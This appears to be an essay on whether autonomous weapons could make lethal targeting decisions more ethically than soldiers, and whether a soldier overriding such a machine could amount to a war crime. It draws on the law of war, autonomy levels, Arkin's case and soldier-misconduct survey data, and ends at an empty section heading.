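# Whether a robot could make lethal decisions more ethically than a soldier, and whether overriding it could become a war crime

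## The question and the terms it uses

Armies have been gradually automating their weapons since the Second World War, and some weapons can now select and attack a target once a person has switched them on. Some roboticists and lawyers argue that such machines could one day decide when to kill more ethically than soldiers do, by following the law of war more closely and harming fewer civilians. The claim remains unsettled, and Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, still presents it as an argument made by the weapons' proponents.

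If proponents are right that a robot could make lethal decisions more ethically than a soldier, then perhaps a soldier who overrides one should answer for what follows, much as a surgeon might have to answer for a patient's death after overriding a better machine. Perhaps a court should also presume that the soldier committed a war crime.

For example, a car might drive towards a military checkpoint at dusk in wartime without slowing down. A soldier stands guard beside a machine with cameras, a thermal sensor and a gun. The car may carry a bomb, or a family who did not see the signal to stop. There are a few seconds left, and the soldier and the machine reach opposite decisions about whether to fire.

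Suppose that the machine has the better record. Over thousands of cars it has mistaken fewer families for bombers than soldiers have, and missed fewer bombers. Getting from that record to a criminal conviction takes four claims:

- Machines could make such decisions better than people.
- If they do, people should defer to them.
- If people should defer, overriding the machine is a fault.
- If the fault is grave enough, it is a crime.

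Each claim needs its own argument, because someone can accept one and reject the next. The machine may be better on average and still be wrong about this car. The soldier may recognise the driver as the man who delivers bread every evening, which is information the machine does not have. Even a soldier who ought to have deferred may have made an understandable mistake, which people usually blame less than recklessness. Many faults, including fatal ones, are not crimes. The word "presume" also needs defending, because a rebuttable presumption treats something as established unless someone produces contrary evidence. Here it would move the burden of proof from the prosecutor to the soldier.

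### Who decides, and who can intervene

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. A decision-support system is software that proposes or assesses targets while a human formally decides whether to attack. The checkpoint machine is an autonomous weapon system if it opens fire by itself, and a decision-support system if it only marks the car on a screen and recommends a shot.

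The US Department of Defense directive of January 2023, which Heller (2023) quotes, classes a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without further input, even if its operator can override it. Writers usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A human in the loop must choose or approve each attack. A human on the loop watches and can stop an attack the machine has begun. With the human out of the loop, the machine attacks without supervision.

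Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a finer scale of five levels, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Applied to the checkpoint, it looks like this:

| Level | Division of work | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | The soldier watches the road and fires |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | The screen marks several cars and the soldier picks one, or none |
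| 3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve | The machine marks the car and waits for the soldier to press a button |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can abort | The machine will fire unless the soldier stops it in time |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without human supervision | The machine fires and nobody is watching |

An override is a human decision that replaces the machine's decision or recommendation in a particular case. What it requires depends on the machine's level in the table. At level 3 the soldier can stop the shot by doing nothing, while at level 4 he has to intervene quickly. If the machine will not fire at either level, he can make it do so only if its designers provided a way. Otherwise he has to use his own rifle. At level 5 there is nothing to override, and the last human decision was to switch the machine on.

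The law professors Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, describe a continuum of autonomy rather than neat categories. A weapon's position on it depends on the operator's training and workload as well as on the software. One person may supervise a single gun or a whole network of them. Human Rights Watch, the organisation behind the best-known call for a ban, counted a weapon as fully autonomous in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* if supervision was so limited that the operator could not veto the weapon's actions in practice. It makes little sense to blame a soldier for how he used, or failed to use, a veto that he had no time to exercise.

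Anderson and Waxman give the American Patriot and Aegis systems and Israel's Iron Dome as examples of highly automated weapons already in service. These defend against missiles, mostly where few civilians are at risk, and operators can override them. When Anderson and Waxman wrote, no weapon could assess for itself whether a person was a civilian. The checkpoint is much harder than missile defence because the decision to fire depends on who is in the car.

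### The rules an attack must meet

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It covers autonomous weapons like any other weapon, and three of its rules apply directly to the decision to fire.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A man driving a car bomb toward a checkpoint is a lawful target, but a family driving home is not, even if their driving is alarming.

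Once a target is lawful, proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Suppose the car does carry a bomb, and a shot would set it off beside a queue of people waiting for a bus. Someone then has to weigh their lives against the advantage of stopping the car there and not further on. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, call this a comparison of "apples and oranges". Lawyers can agree about obvious cases, but no accepted formula settles the others. This is awkward for a programmer, because software needs numbers, or some learned substitute for them, and the legal test is only whether the harm is "excessive".

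Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets, spare civilians and cancel attacks that prove unlawful. At the checkpoint, that could mean a warning light, a shot into the road, or two more seconds of looking. The attacker must act reasonably and in good faith. As Anderson and Waxman explain, decisions are judged on the information available at the time.

A war crime is a serious violation of the law of war for which a court can punish an individual, and it usually requires intent or knowledge. A state can violate that law, and owe reparations for it, without any individual being a criminal. Suppose three soldiers each fire on the car and kill a family. The first had good reason to think it was a bomb and had taken every precaution he had time for, so he may have broken no rule. The second had a working warning light but didn't bother to use it. He probably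 failed in his duty to take precautions, and his army may discipline him, but carelessness alone usually falls short of a war crime. The third committed a war crime, because he saw children in the back seat, understood that the car was harmless, and fired anyway.

A machine complicates this, because its output is evidence of what the soldier knew. If the screen showed a warning that the car held civilians and the careless soldier fired anyway, a prosecutor could argue that he should be treated like the murderer. The soldier could reply that he saw the warning and did not believe it.

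### Stopping the machine, and firing against it

So far "override" has covered two very different acts. A human overrides to hold when the machine would fire, or recommends firing, and the human prevents the attack. For example, the machine classifies a car as a bomb, but the soldier hits the stop button because he thinks he sees a family. A human overrides to fire when the machine refuses to attack, or advises against it, and the human attacks anyway. For example, the machine classifies a car as harmless, but the soldier shoots.

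If the soldier who held fire was wrong, a bomber reaches the checkpoint and kills people, whereas if the soldier who fired was wrong, he has killed a family. The rules of distinction and proportionality restrict attacks but do not require them. Mistakenly holding fire may breach an order or betray the comrades the soldier was there to protect, but it does not look much like a war crime. Anyone who proposes to presume a war crime from any override has to explain why holding fire should be included.

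An override is more plausibly a war crime when the human uses it to fire. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* considers the bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It argues that a drone built to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design would not have fired on a building that displayed a red cross or red crescent. A human might have overridden the refusal, but the machine would first have warned him that he might be about to commit a war crime. No such drone was there, so this is conjecture, and it depends on the building displaying an emblem and the sensors reading it correctly. In this scenario, the override would be incriminating because the human would have attacked deliberately after an explicit warning.

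A machine's refusal to fire does not necessarily mean that the shot would be illegal. Anderson and Waxman point out that an army could set a weapon to limits far stricter than the law requires, such as never firing if it detects a civilian. They see this as a way to field machines lawfully before anyone has worked out how to program proportionality. But a checkpoint machine with that setting would refuse to fire at a real car bomb whenever a pedestrian was in view, even if the law allowed the shot. A soldier who overrode the machine and fired in that situation would not break any rule of war. A refusal therefore cannot count against a soldier until someone knows what the machine refused to do and why.

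### Where the question came from

The question became pressing during the Iraq war. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* reports that American forces invaded with no robotic systems on the ground and had about 12,000 there by the end of 2008. Meanwhile, Arkin, who works at Georgia Tech, had written a long technical report on how to build the law of war into an armed robot's software. Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* quotes part of its conclusion, where Arkin calls his steps "very preliminary" but still "the beginnings of an ethical robotic warfighter". Slashdot's *Examining the Ethical Implications of Robots in War* (2008) quotes more of the passage, including the goal of robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity". This was a research aim, and in 2014 Arkin was still describing machine compliance with the law as a testable hypothesis.

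In May 2008 Kenneth Anderson recommended Arkin's work in *Battlefield Robotics, a Very Brief Introduction*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, and asked whether the whole problem was one of translating existing rules into a form that a machine could use. His next post, *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier?*, contains the earliest medical comparison in this line of writing. He suggested that a robot might only advise, with a human deciding in real time, and would then resemble a medical diagnostic computer. But he noted that in house-to-house fighting, soldiers might depend totally on a computer that combined many streams of information, and human control might be "more theoretical than real".

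The comparison was with diagnosis, not surgery. A diagnostic computer leaves the doctor to act, while overriding a surgical robot that operates by itself means taking over partway through the operation. The checkpoint machine resembles the diagnostic computer at levels 2 and 3 of the table and the surgical robot from level 4 on.

Anderson also doubted that an ideal soldier was the right model for a robot. A robot's existence lacks the moral worth of a soldier's life, so it is unclear why a robot should value its own survival at all when civilians are at risk. The soldier at the checkpoint may fire early because a bomb would kill him, but a robot there alone could let the car come closer and look again. Duck of Minerva's *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons*, written later the same year, singled out this question as going beyond the usual dispute about whether robots could outperform soldiers.

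Four years later, Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) distinguished two approaches to the subject: reasoning forward from existing technology, or backward from an imagined, genuinely autonomous robot soldier. The idea that overriding a machine might be a crime makes sense only in the second approach, which assumes that the better machine already exists. Anderson and Waxman's essay of the same year and title mostly took the first approach. They described a robot that alerts a human, who decides whether to shoot, and a later version in which the human decides only "whether to override and veto a machine-initiated attack". They also expected people under pressure to trust the machine's judgement over their own.

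Courts had rarely if ever held a commander liable for a good-faith judgement about proportionality. In a footnote to that essay, Anderson and Waxman predicted that this would change once machines produced estimates of civilian harm, because lawyers in a war crimes trial or a civil suit would demand the code and the assumptions behind it. They worried that such challenges would become routine. But a recorded estimate would also give a prosecutor the evidence needed to show that a commander had gone against the machine.

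Anderson and Waxman introduce the comparison to surgery in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), which lists robot surgery alongside driverless cars as a life-or-death task that people will hand to machines because the machines prove safer. The two lawyers suggest that a public used to this may expect the same on the battlefield and may find it "morally objectionable" not to use the better technology. They repeat the point in 2017 and add that the rules should be neutral between human and machine, so that whichever does less harm is preferred. That supports deferring to the better machine, at least as a general policy. They do not argue in any of the three essays that overriding it is malpractice or a crime.

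Anderson and Waxman's view of criminal law weighs against treating a soldier's override as a war crime. Critics of autonomous weapons object that there may be nobody to punish when a machine kills wrongfully. Anderson and Waxman answer that trials of individuals are only one way to enforce the law of war, and that the law protects people best when it binds a whole side through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. Someone could accept their claims about better machines and still conclude that the army, rather than the individual soldier, should answer for a bad override.

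## What it would mean for a machine to be ethically superior

When people say that a machine could be more ethical than a soldier, they may mean any of five things:

- The machine would cause fewer wrongful deaths.
- It would comply more closely with the law of war.
- It would judge better in cases where the rules give no answer, or a bad one.
- It would act for the right reasons.
- It could answer for what it did.

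Proponents usually focus on deaths and compliance, while many critics care more about judgement, reasons and answerability. A machine could do well on the first two and fail on everything else, so the two sides can agree about what it would do at the checkpoint and still disagree about whether it is ethically superior.

### Fewer deaths and fewer violations

A machine could kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do without complying better with the law. Suppose that soldiers at one checkpoint kill ten innocent drivers in a year, but break no rule because they took every feasible precaution and each mistake was reasonable. A machine at a similar checkpoint kills only five, but each time its software skipped the warning light to save a second, so the army using it has broken the law more often. A machine could also comply perfectly and still kill people whom a soldier would have spared, because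 proportionality allows some foreseen civilian deaths.

Writers disagree about how much a machine must understand to comply with the law. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that distinguishing combatants from civilians often requires no insight into anybody's mind. The law allows an attack on a soldier in enemy uniform almost anywhere, even if he is asleep, so a machine mostly has to recognise the uniform, though it would also have to notice if he was wounded or surrendering. Heller cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with almost 95% accuracy, about as well as people do. But a muddy uniform at dusk is much harder to recognise than clothes in a shop photograph, and one error in twenty would be terrible at a checkpoint. Heller's legal point is stronger,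 but it does not help with the car, because the driver wears no uniform whether he is a bomber or a father.

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) thinks that following the law is harder than proponents assume, because rules differ so much in how they guide action. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0" leaves nothing to interpret. A general rule against harming people applies in many situations that nobody listed in advance, and most laws fall somewhere in between. Soldiers grasp these differences without being able to state them, but a programmer has to make them explicit or find a way to avoid having to.

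MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks applying rules is easier for a machine than perceiving the world. A program can check a tax return once someone has entered the figures, but when he wrote, recognising a signature on a cheque was still very hard. He also describes some people as seeing law as clear rules that officials apply literally and without bias, which suits a machine well, and others as seeing it as a continuing argument about what the rules should be and where they apply, which suits a machine much less. Recognising a uniform is close to literal rule-following, while deciding whether civilian deaths would be "excessive" looks much more like an argument.

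### Judgement where the rules run out

The law of war restricts attacks but rarely requires them, so soldiers can show more restraint than the law demands, and people often admire them for it.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recalls serving on a sniper team near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan in 2004. A girl of about five or six walked a long loop around the team's position with some goats. She had a radio, and the soldiers later realised she was scouting for the Taliban. Fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre believes the team could lawfully have shot her, because she was taking a direct part in hostilities and the law sets no minimum age for that, but nobody suggested it. He thinks a machine programmed to attack lawful targets would have killed her.

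His reading is open to challenge, because 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends using no more force against a lawful target than the military purpose requires. By that standard, the team may have had a legal reason to spare her as well as a moral one, though not every government accepts the recommendation. Even so, the team didn't need legal advice to rule out shooting a small child.

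Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) discusses "naked soldiers", enemies whom a soldier sees at a moment when they look like anyone else. One example comes from the poet Robert Graves's memoir of the First World War. While sniping, Graves saw a German having a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, had a similar reaction to a man running while holding up his trousers, and did not fire. Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow killing such men.

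The girl and the bather are different tests for a machine. Most people would think it wrong to kill the girl, even if the law allowed it. Sparing the bather was kind, but it is less clear that Graves had a duty to do it, since the man might have shot one of Graves's friends the next day. Mercy also varies between soldiers, and the sergeant killed the German anyway, as a machine without mercy would have done.

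Designers could forbid a machine to fire at children, as Anderson and Waxman suggested when they proposed limits stricter than the law. Such a machine would also have spared the girl with the goats, if it had recognised her as a child. But someone would have to think of the exception beforehand, whereas Scharre's team did not need a rule to spare her.

Some philosophers believe that no list of exceptions could ever be complete. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser based the first of two objections to autonomous weapons on this idea in 2015. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) summarises that objection: a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles, and nobody can, so a machine cannot exercise moral judgement. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser draw partly on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that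 however subtle the code, there would always be cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. The girl is such a case for any code that permits attacks on everyone who takes a direct part in hostilities.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that machines need a list. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* points out that a machine can also learn from a large set of sample cases, without anyone writing down the principles behind them. It would then not need a complete code, but it would still depend on its examples, and thousands of ordinary firefights might not include a child with a radio.

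Judgement can also conflict with compliance. MacIntosh argues that understanding the law includes knowing that people should sometimes break it. But an army that wanted a machine because it would obey the law perfectly would be unlikely to want it to decide when the law was mistaken.

A machine with poor moral judgement might still choose targets more ethically than a soldier if it makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, such as taking a pushchair for a bomb. A practical mistake is carrying out a sound decision badly, for instance by firing too late. A moral mistake is getting the facts right but drawing the wrong moral conclusion from them. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* describes a hypothetical soldier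 who has sound moral judgement but is slow and sees poorly, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral understanding does so 5% of the time. The numbers are invented, but a gap that large would make it hard to justify sending the soldier merely because he would understand what he was doing.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second objection, which would apply even to a machine that never chose a wrong target. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reconstructs and criticises it. It goes roughly like this:

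1. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how states may fight, requires leaders to go to war for the right reasons. If a country has been invaded but its leaders really want their neighbour's oil, the invasion does not excuse them.
2. The same requirement applies to every decision about life and death during the war, including a soldier's decision to fire.
3. Machines cannot act for moral reasons.
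4. Leaving such decisions to a machine therefore breaks the requirement, even if the machine chooses the same targets as a good soldier.

They support this with the example of a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would cause as a reason not to do it. His country is defending itself against an invasion, and he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders. He respects distinction and proportionality and kills large numbers of enemy soldiers without ever seeing their suffering as bad. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine.

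Dombrovszki disputes the second step. Traditional just war theory requires the right intention from the leaders who start a war, and only some philosophers extend this to everyone who fights. He thinks that in a chain of command it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intention. That seems a little hasty, because people do care about the motives of ordinary soldiers. We think worse of a soldier who lawfully shoots an enemy out of racial hatred, for example. But we can do so without concluding that the shot itself was wrong, or that the army should have held its fire. The objection works only if bad or missing motives count against the killing itself, and the example of the sociopathic soldier may show only that they reflect badly on the person who kills.

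Another reply is that the objection requires something nobody expects of weapons. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* points out that we do not expect a bullet or a guided missile to be respectful before it strikes. Nor do we expect respect from dogs in war, which are conscious but lack the capacity for moral reflection. Demanding it of them would be a "category mistake", and the same goes for robots. The comparison is incomplete, because a soldier aims the bullet and a handler releases the dog, so someone had reasons for attacking that target. At levels 4 and 5, the machine picks the target itself.

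Defense One suggests that the moral reflection could happen earlier, among the people who design and deploy the weapon. Heller goes further and says that the machine decides nothing, because the people who set its targeting rules have already decided. Militaries have accepted this kind of decision for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine in range without the crew choosing a particular one. Heller's argument works well for the torpedo, because a submarine it meets in wartime is very likely to be a warship. It works less well at the checkpoint, where the officer who switched on the machine knew that it would meet both bombers and families, and left it to tell them apart.

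The people in the car may not care about any of this. If they had to choose between two guards, they would presumably want the one less likely to shoot them by mistake, whatever its reasons. Heller argues that even people who are going to die might prefer a machine, because it would feel no hatred for their race or religion and its better aim might kill them more quickly. He also borrows MacIntosh's suggestion that it may be worse to die at the hands of someone who could have taken pity on you and didn't. This is mostly conjecture about what victims want. Heller discusses some data on drone killings in Yemen, which suggest that people fear machines more than human attackers, but he notes that those drones had human operators, so the data cannot show how people feel about autonomous weapons.

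Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede, in a passage Heller quotes, that if the weapons could cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this "might very well override" their worry about reasons. Their view is therefore compatible with using the machine when it saves enough lives, though they would deny that this made it a good moral agent.

Being answerable is a separate matter, because a person can act for terrible reasons and still answer for it. A soldier who shoots a family can explain himself, apologise, feel remorse and stand trial, while a machine can at most produce a record of what its sensors detected and what its software did. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. Such a robot would be easier to correct, but a bereaved parent probably would not regard correcting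 it as holding someone to account. The problem of the responsibility gap is whether a designer or commander could fairly answer in its place.

### Which human the machine has to beat

Heller accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and then does what he has decided to do. Real soldiers are subject to biases, exhaustion and strong emotions, especially in combat. Heller also argues that soldiers in a firefight rarely have time to think about what taking a life means, and that most simply want to survive. If he is right, having a human pull the trigger does not guarantee moral reflection.

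Soldiers who break the law of war nearly always understand what it required of them. Heller's comparison leaves out this understanding, which Schieman regards as morally important even when soldiers do not act on it. It matters for blame, because we can condemn the soldier who shot the children only if he knew better, but it did not protect the children.

Heller's own comparison is also uneven because he compares real soldiers, with all the faults that psychologists have measured, to mostly future machines. He thinks it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law better than people do. A fair comparison would be between today's soldiers and today's machines, or between the best soldiers we could train and the best machines we could build.

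Writers use quite different standards for ethical superiority. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* requires only that the machine do better than the average soldier. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the usual standard as a "competent and conscientious" soldier, which is more demanding. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) compares the machine with existing weapons, such as drones, that have a human in the loop. A drone crew sits far from danger and may have time to watch a target, so it could be harder to outperform than a guard at a checkpoint.

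Some invented numbers show how much depends on this choice. Suppose the machine fires on 6 of every 1,000 harmless cars.

| Soldier at the checkpoint | Harmless cars fired on, per 1,000 | Does the machine, at 6, do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | Yes |
| Well trained and rested | 4 | No |
| Frightened, the day after a bombing | 25 | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Average, assisted by the machine | Between 0.06 and 6 | No, though it may do equally well |

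In the last row, a shot requires both the machine's recommendation and the soldier's approval, as at level 3. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same harmless car in 0.006 × 0.010 of cases, or 0.06 per 1,000 cars. If the soldier simply approved whatever the machine recommended, the rate would stay at 6 per 1,000. The actual rate would probably fall in between, because a car speeding towards them at dusk can fool them both.

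Requiring agreement also lets more bombers through. If the machine recognises 95% of bombers and the soldier 90%, and their mistakes are again unrelated, both will recognise only 85.5%. Assisting the soldier would then make families in cars much safer but put everyone standing at the checkpoint in more danger. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes "centaur warfighting", in which the military hopes to combine machine precision with a human's awareness of the situation. Whether such a team does better than a machine alone depends on how the two share the decision and which mistakes do more harm.

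The argument about reasons also depends on which soldiers the machine is compared with. A machine that has no reasons looks worse than ideal soldiers, who kill only when they should and for the right reasons. But ordinary soldiers sometimes kill out of anger or revenge, and having no reasons may be better than having those. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* adds that even if someone prefers ideal soldiers, one could reply that using machines could save human lives.

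When an army is deciding whether to post a machine at a checkpoint, it makes sense to compare the machine with whatever the army would otherwise post there. If the alternative is exhausted conscripts, it doesn't matter that a well-rested veteran would do better than the machine. But if the army could easily train and rest its guards, comparing the machine with frightened ones overstates the machine's advantage. The comparison also depends on where the machine would be used. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes a proposal by the philosopher Susanne Burri that a conscientious commander should use such weapons only where they can reliably identify lawful targets. Even if a machine outperformed every soldier at hunting submarines, that would give the army no reason to put it on a road full of families.

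All of these comparisons use a soldier as the standard, which may be too lenient in light of Anderson's 2008 question about robots with no life to protect. A soldier who fires early because he is afraid of dying has an excuse that the machine lacks. Defense One raises the question of whether a robot needs to shoot to kill, given that it has no duty to protect itself. The case for restraint is weaker if soldiers or people in a bus queue are next to the robot, because waiting then puts them at risk.

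In an Opinio Juris post, Anderson recalled asking Walzer whether soldiers' lives could count against civilians' lives simply as lives, apart from their military value. Walzer replied that he did not see how the distinction between combatants and civilians could survive if they did. Anderson observed that, in practice, commanders describe protecting their own troops as a military advantage. If Walzer is right, a machine that accepted more risk than a soldier might only be doing what soldiers should already be doing.

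### The ethical Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with hidden partners and tries to tell which is a machine. An ethical Turing test, sometimes called a moral Turing test, replaces the conversation with moral decisions. MacIntosh argues that a machine would only have to do its own job well enough, not act with perfect wisdom in every situation, just as an army does not expect a private to plan a campaign. He cites a version by Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, in which an army may deploy a robot once someone has shown that it can respect the law of war at least as well as a human in similar circumstances.

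A machine that passes because nobody can tell its decisions from a soldier's may be no more ethical than he is, since it could have copied his panicked decisions along with his sensible ones. Vilmer's version of the test is more useful because it measures performance, but the examiners would need to know the right answers. They could check whether a car had held a bomb, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a particular number of civilian deaths was excessive.

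For the checkpoint, the examiners could show soldiers and the machine the same recordings of approaching cars, then mark the decisions without knowing who had made them. If the machine makes no mistakes in a number of independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below three divided by that number. To show that it fires on fewer than one harmless car in 1,000, the examiners would therefore have to test it on about 3,000 harmless cars without it firing on any. The recordings would also have to resemble the cars it would later meet, and bombers who knew about the machine might learn to imitate the way families drive. If the examiners described the scenes in words instead, they would not test perception, which MacIntosh considers the harder part.

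A machine could score well and still make a terrible mistake in a rare case. It might pass thousands of trials with cars and then shoot a girl with a radio, because the trials had never included anyone like her. Examiners would also learn nothing about its reasons from a pass, because they would see only its decisions. The sociopathic soldier would pass too, since he obeys the rules.

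## The argument that machines could behave better than soldiers

Arkin's case for the robot begins with the failings of soldiers. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), accepts that no robot will behave perfectly in battle, but he is "convinced" that robots can behave more ethically than soldiers are capable of behaving. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the law of war, even after training.
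2. Fear, anger, the desire for revenge and the instinct for self-preservation cause many of these violations.
3. Engineers can build machines that have none of these.
4. Programmers can write the relevant law into a machine's software.
5. Machines could therefore follow the law better than soldiers do, and harm fewer civilians, without being perfect.

### How often soldiers break the rules

Arkin relies mainly on a survey by the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which worked in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Army Surgeon General's office set up the team at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, mainly to assess the troops' mental health. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments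 on US soldiers* describes, and interviewed commanders and held focus groups. The survey was the first in its series to include questions about ethics.

About 10% of the troops said that they had mistreated civilians, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. Arkin and the Sun Journal give these figures for some of the other questions:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
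|---|---|---|
| Agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to get important information | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

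Published accounts of the survey differ slightly. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13% of the soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily, which is already above 10%, and that 6% had hit or kicked a civilian. It also reports that 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55%, and HuffPost reported "a little more than half" at the time. By either figure, about half of the soldiers did not commit to reporting a comrade. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes the 45% and 60% as troops who "would not report" a comrade, although some of them may have been unsure.

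Self-reports are weak evidence. Someone who has beaten a civilian has a reason to deny it, so the true rates may be higher than reported. On the other hand, HuffPost reported that officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the surveyed rates may be higher than those among American troops in general. The answers about reporting a comrade are only predictions, and people may act differently when the comrade is a friend. More importantly, the misconduct figures cover blows and broken property, not how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which we would need to know to compare soldiers with a machine at a checkpoint.

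Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, argue that soldiers behave unlawfully so often that outperforming them "appears to be a low standard to satisfy". That conclusion seems hasty, because a soldier who offends once may have behaved properly hundreds of times. If each soldier deals with 300 civilians during a tour, and 6% of soldiers hit one civilian each, there is one unnecessary blow in every 5,000 encounters. A machine that made one serious error in every 1,000 encounters would be much worse, even though 6% sounds like a lot.

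Armies can also improve their soldiers' conduct. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade of about 3,500 in Iraq whose officers led 60- to 90-minute discussions of clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. They surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted, which could explain some of the change, and other things may have changed in the brigade between the surveys. Still, the results count against Arkin's view that normal people "by their very nature" cannot keep to the law in battle even with training. If this training can make soldiers behave much better, machines should have to behave better than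 soldiers who have had it.

### Anger, orders and honest mistakes

Some evidence suggests that emotions lead soldiers to commit violations. In the MHAT IV survey, angry troops were about twice as likely as calmer ones to report mistreating civilians, and troops who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that misconduct became more frequent as stress increased. Arkin also cites a Vietnam study in which all the men who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants, compared with a third of those who had been in moderate combat and 8% of those who had been in light combat.

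Heavy combat makes people angry, but it also gives them more opportunities to do harm, and a robot on the same patrols would have those opportunities too. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical conduct better than anything else they measured. Once they took combat into account, post-traumatic stress disorder no longer made a significant difference.

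Some violations do not come from emotion. Arkin borrows a list of reasons for killing civilians from Hugo Slim's *Killing Civilians* (2008), which includes revenge but also punishing a population, gaining a strategic advantage and looting. A commander can calmly order killings for any of the last three reasons. Arkin replies that such thinking is "alien" to artificial intelligence and that nobody should build it into a weapon. This is a good answer to the worry that a robot might become cruel by itself, but it does not help if the commander is cruel. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, while a robot would refuse only if someone had programmed it to and nobody had disabled that function.

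Some wrongful deaths are honest mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, thought a warplane was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing. Arkin blames this partly on "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Fear probably contributed too, so wrongful deaths can't be neatly divided into those caused by emotion and those caused by bad perception. A guard who sees a bomber in every car the day after a bombing is making the same kind of mistake.

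The number of lives a machine could save by not feeling anger depends on how many wrongful killings are caused by anger and how many by misidentification. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians in a year, 20 in anger and 80 because they mistake them for fighters. A machine that felt no anger but was no better at recognising people would still kill 80. If it misidentified people 25% more often than soldiers do, it would kill 100, no fewer than the soldiers. Halving the misidentifications would save 40 lives, twice as many as eliminating the killings done in anger.

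Drone crews give a rough idea of how soldiers behave when they don't fear for their own lives. They may sit thousands of miles from the people they attack, but Arkin cites press reports from 2010 that blame a drone crew for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Safety alone evidently did not prevent those mistakes, though this doesn't show that fear is harmless, because crews can still be tired, eager or under pressure.

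### What a machine can do without

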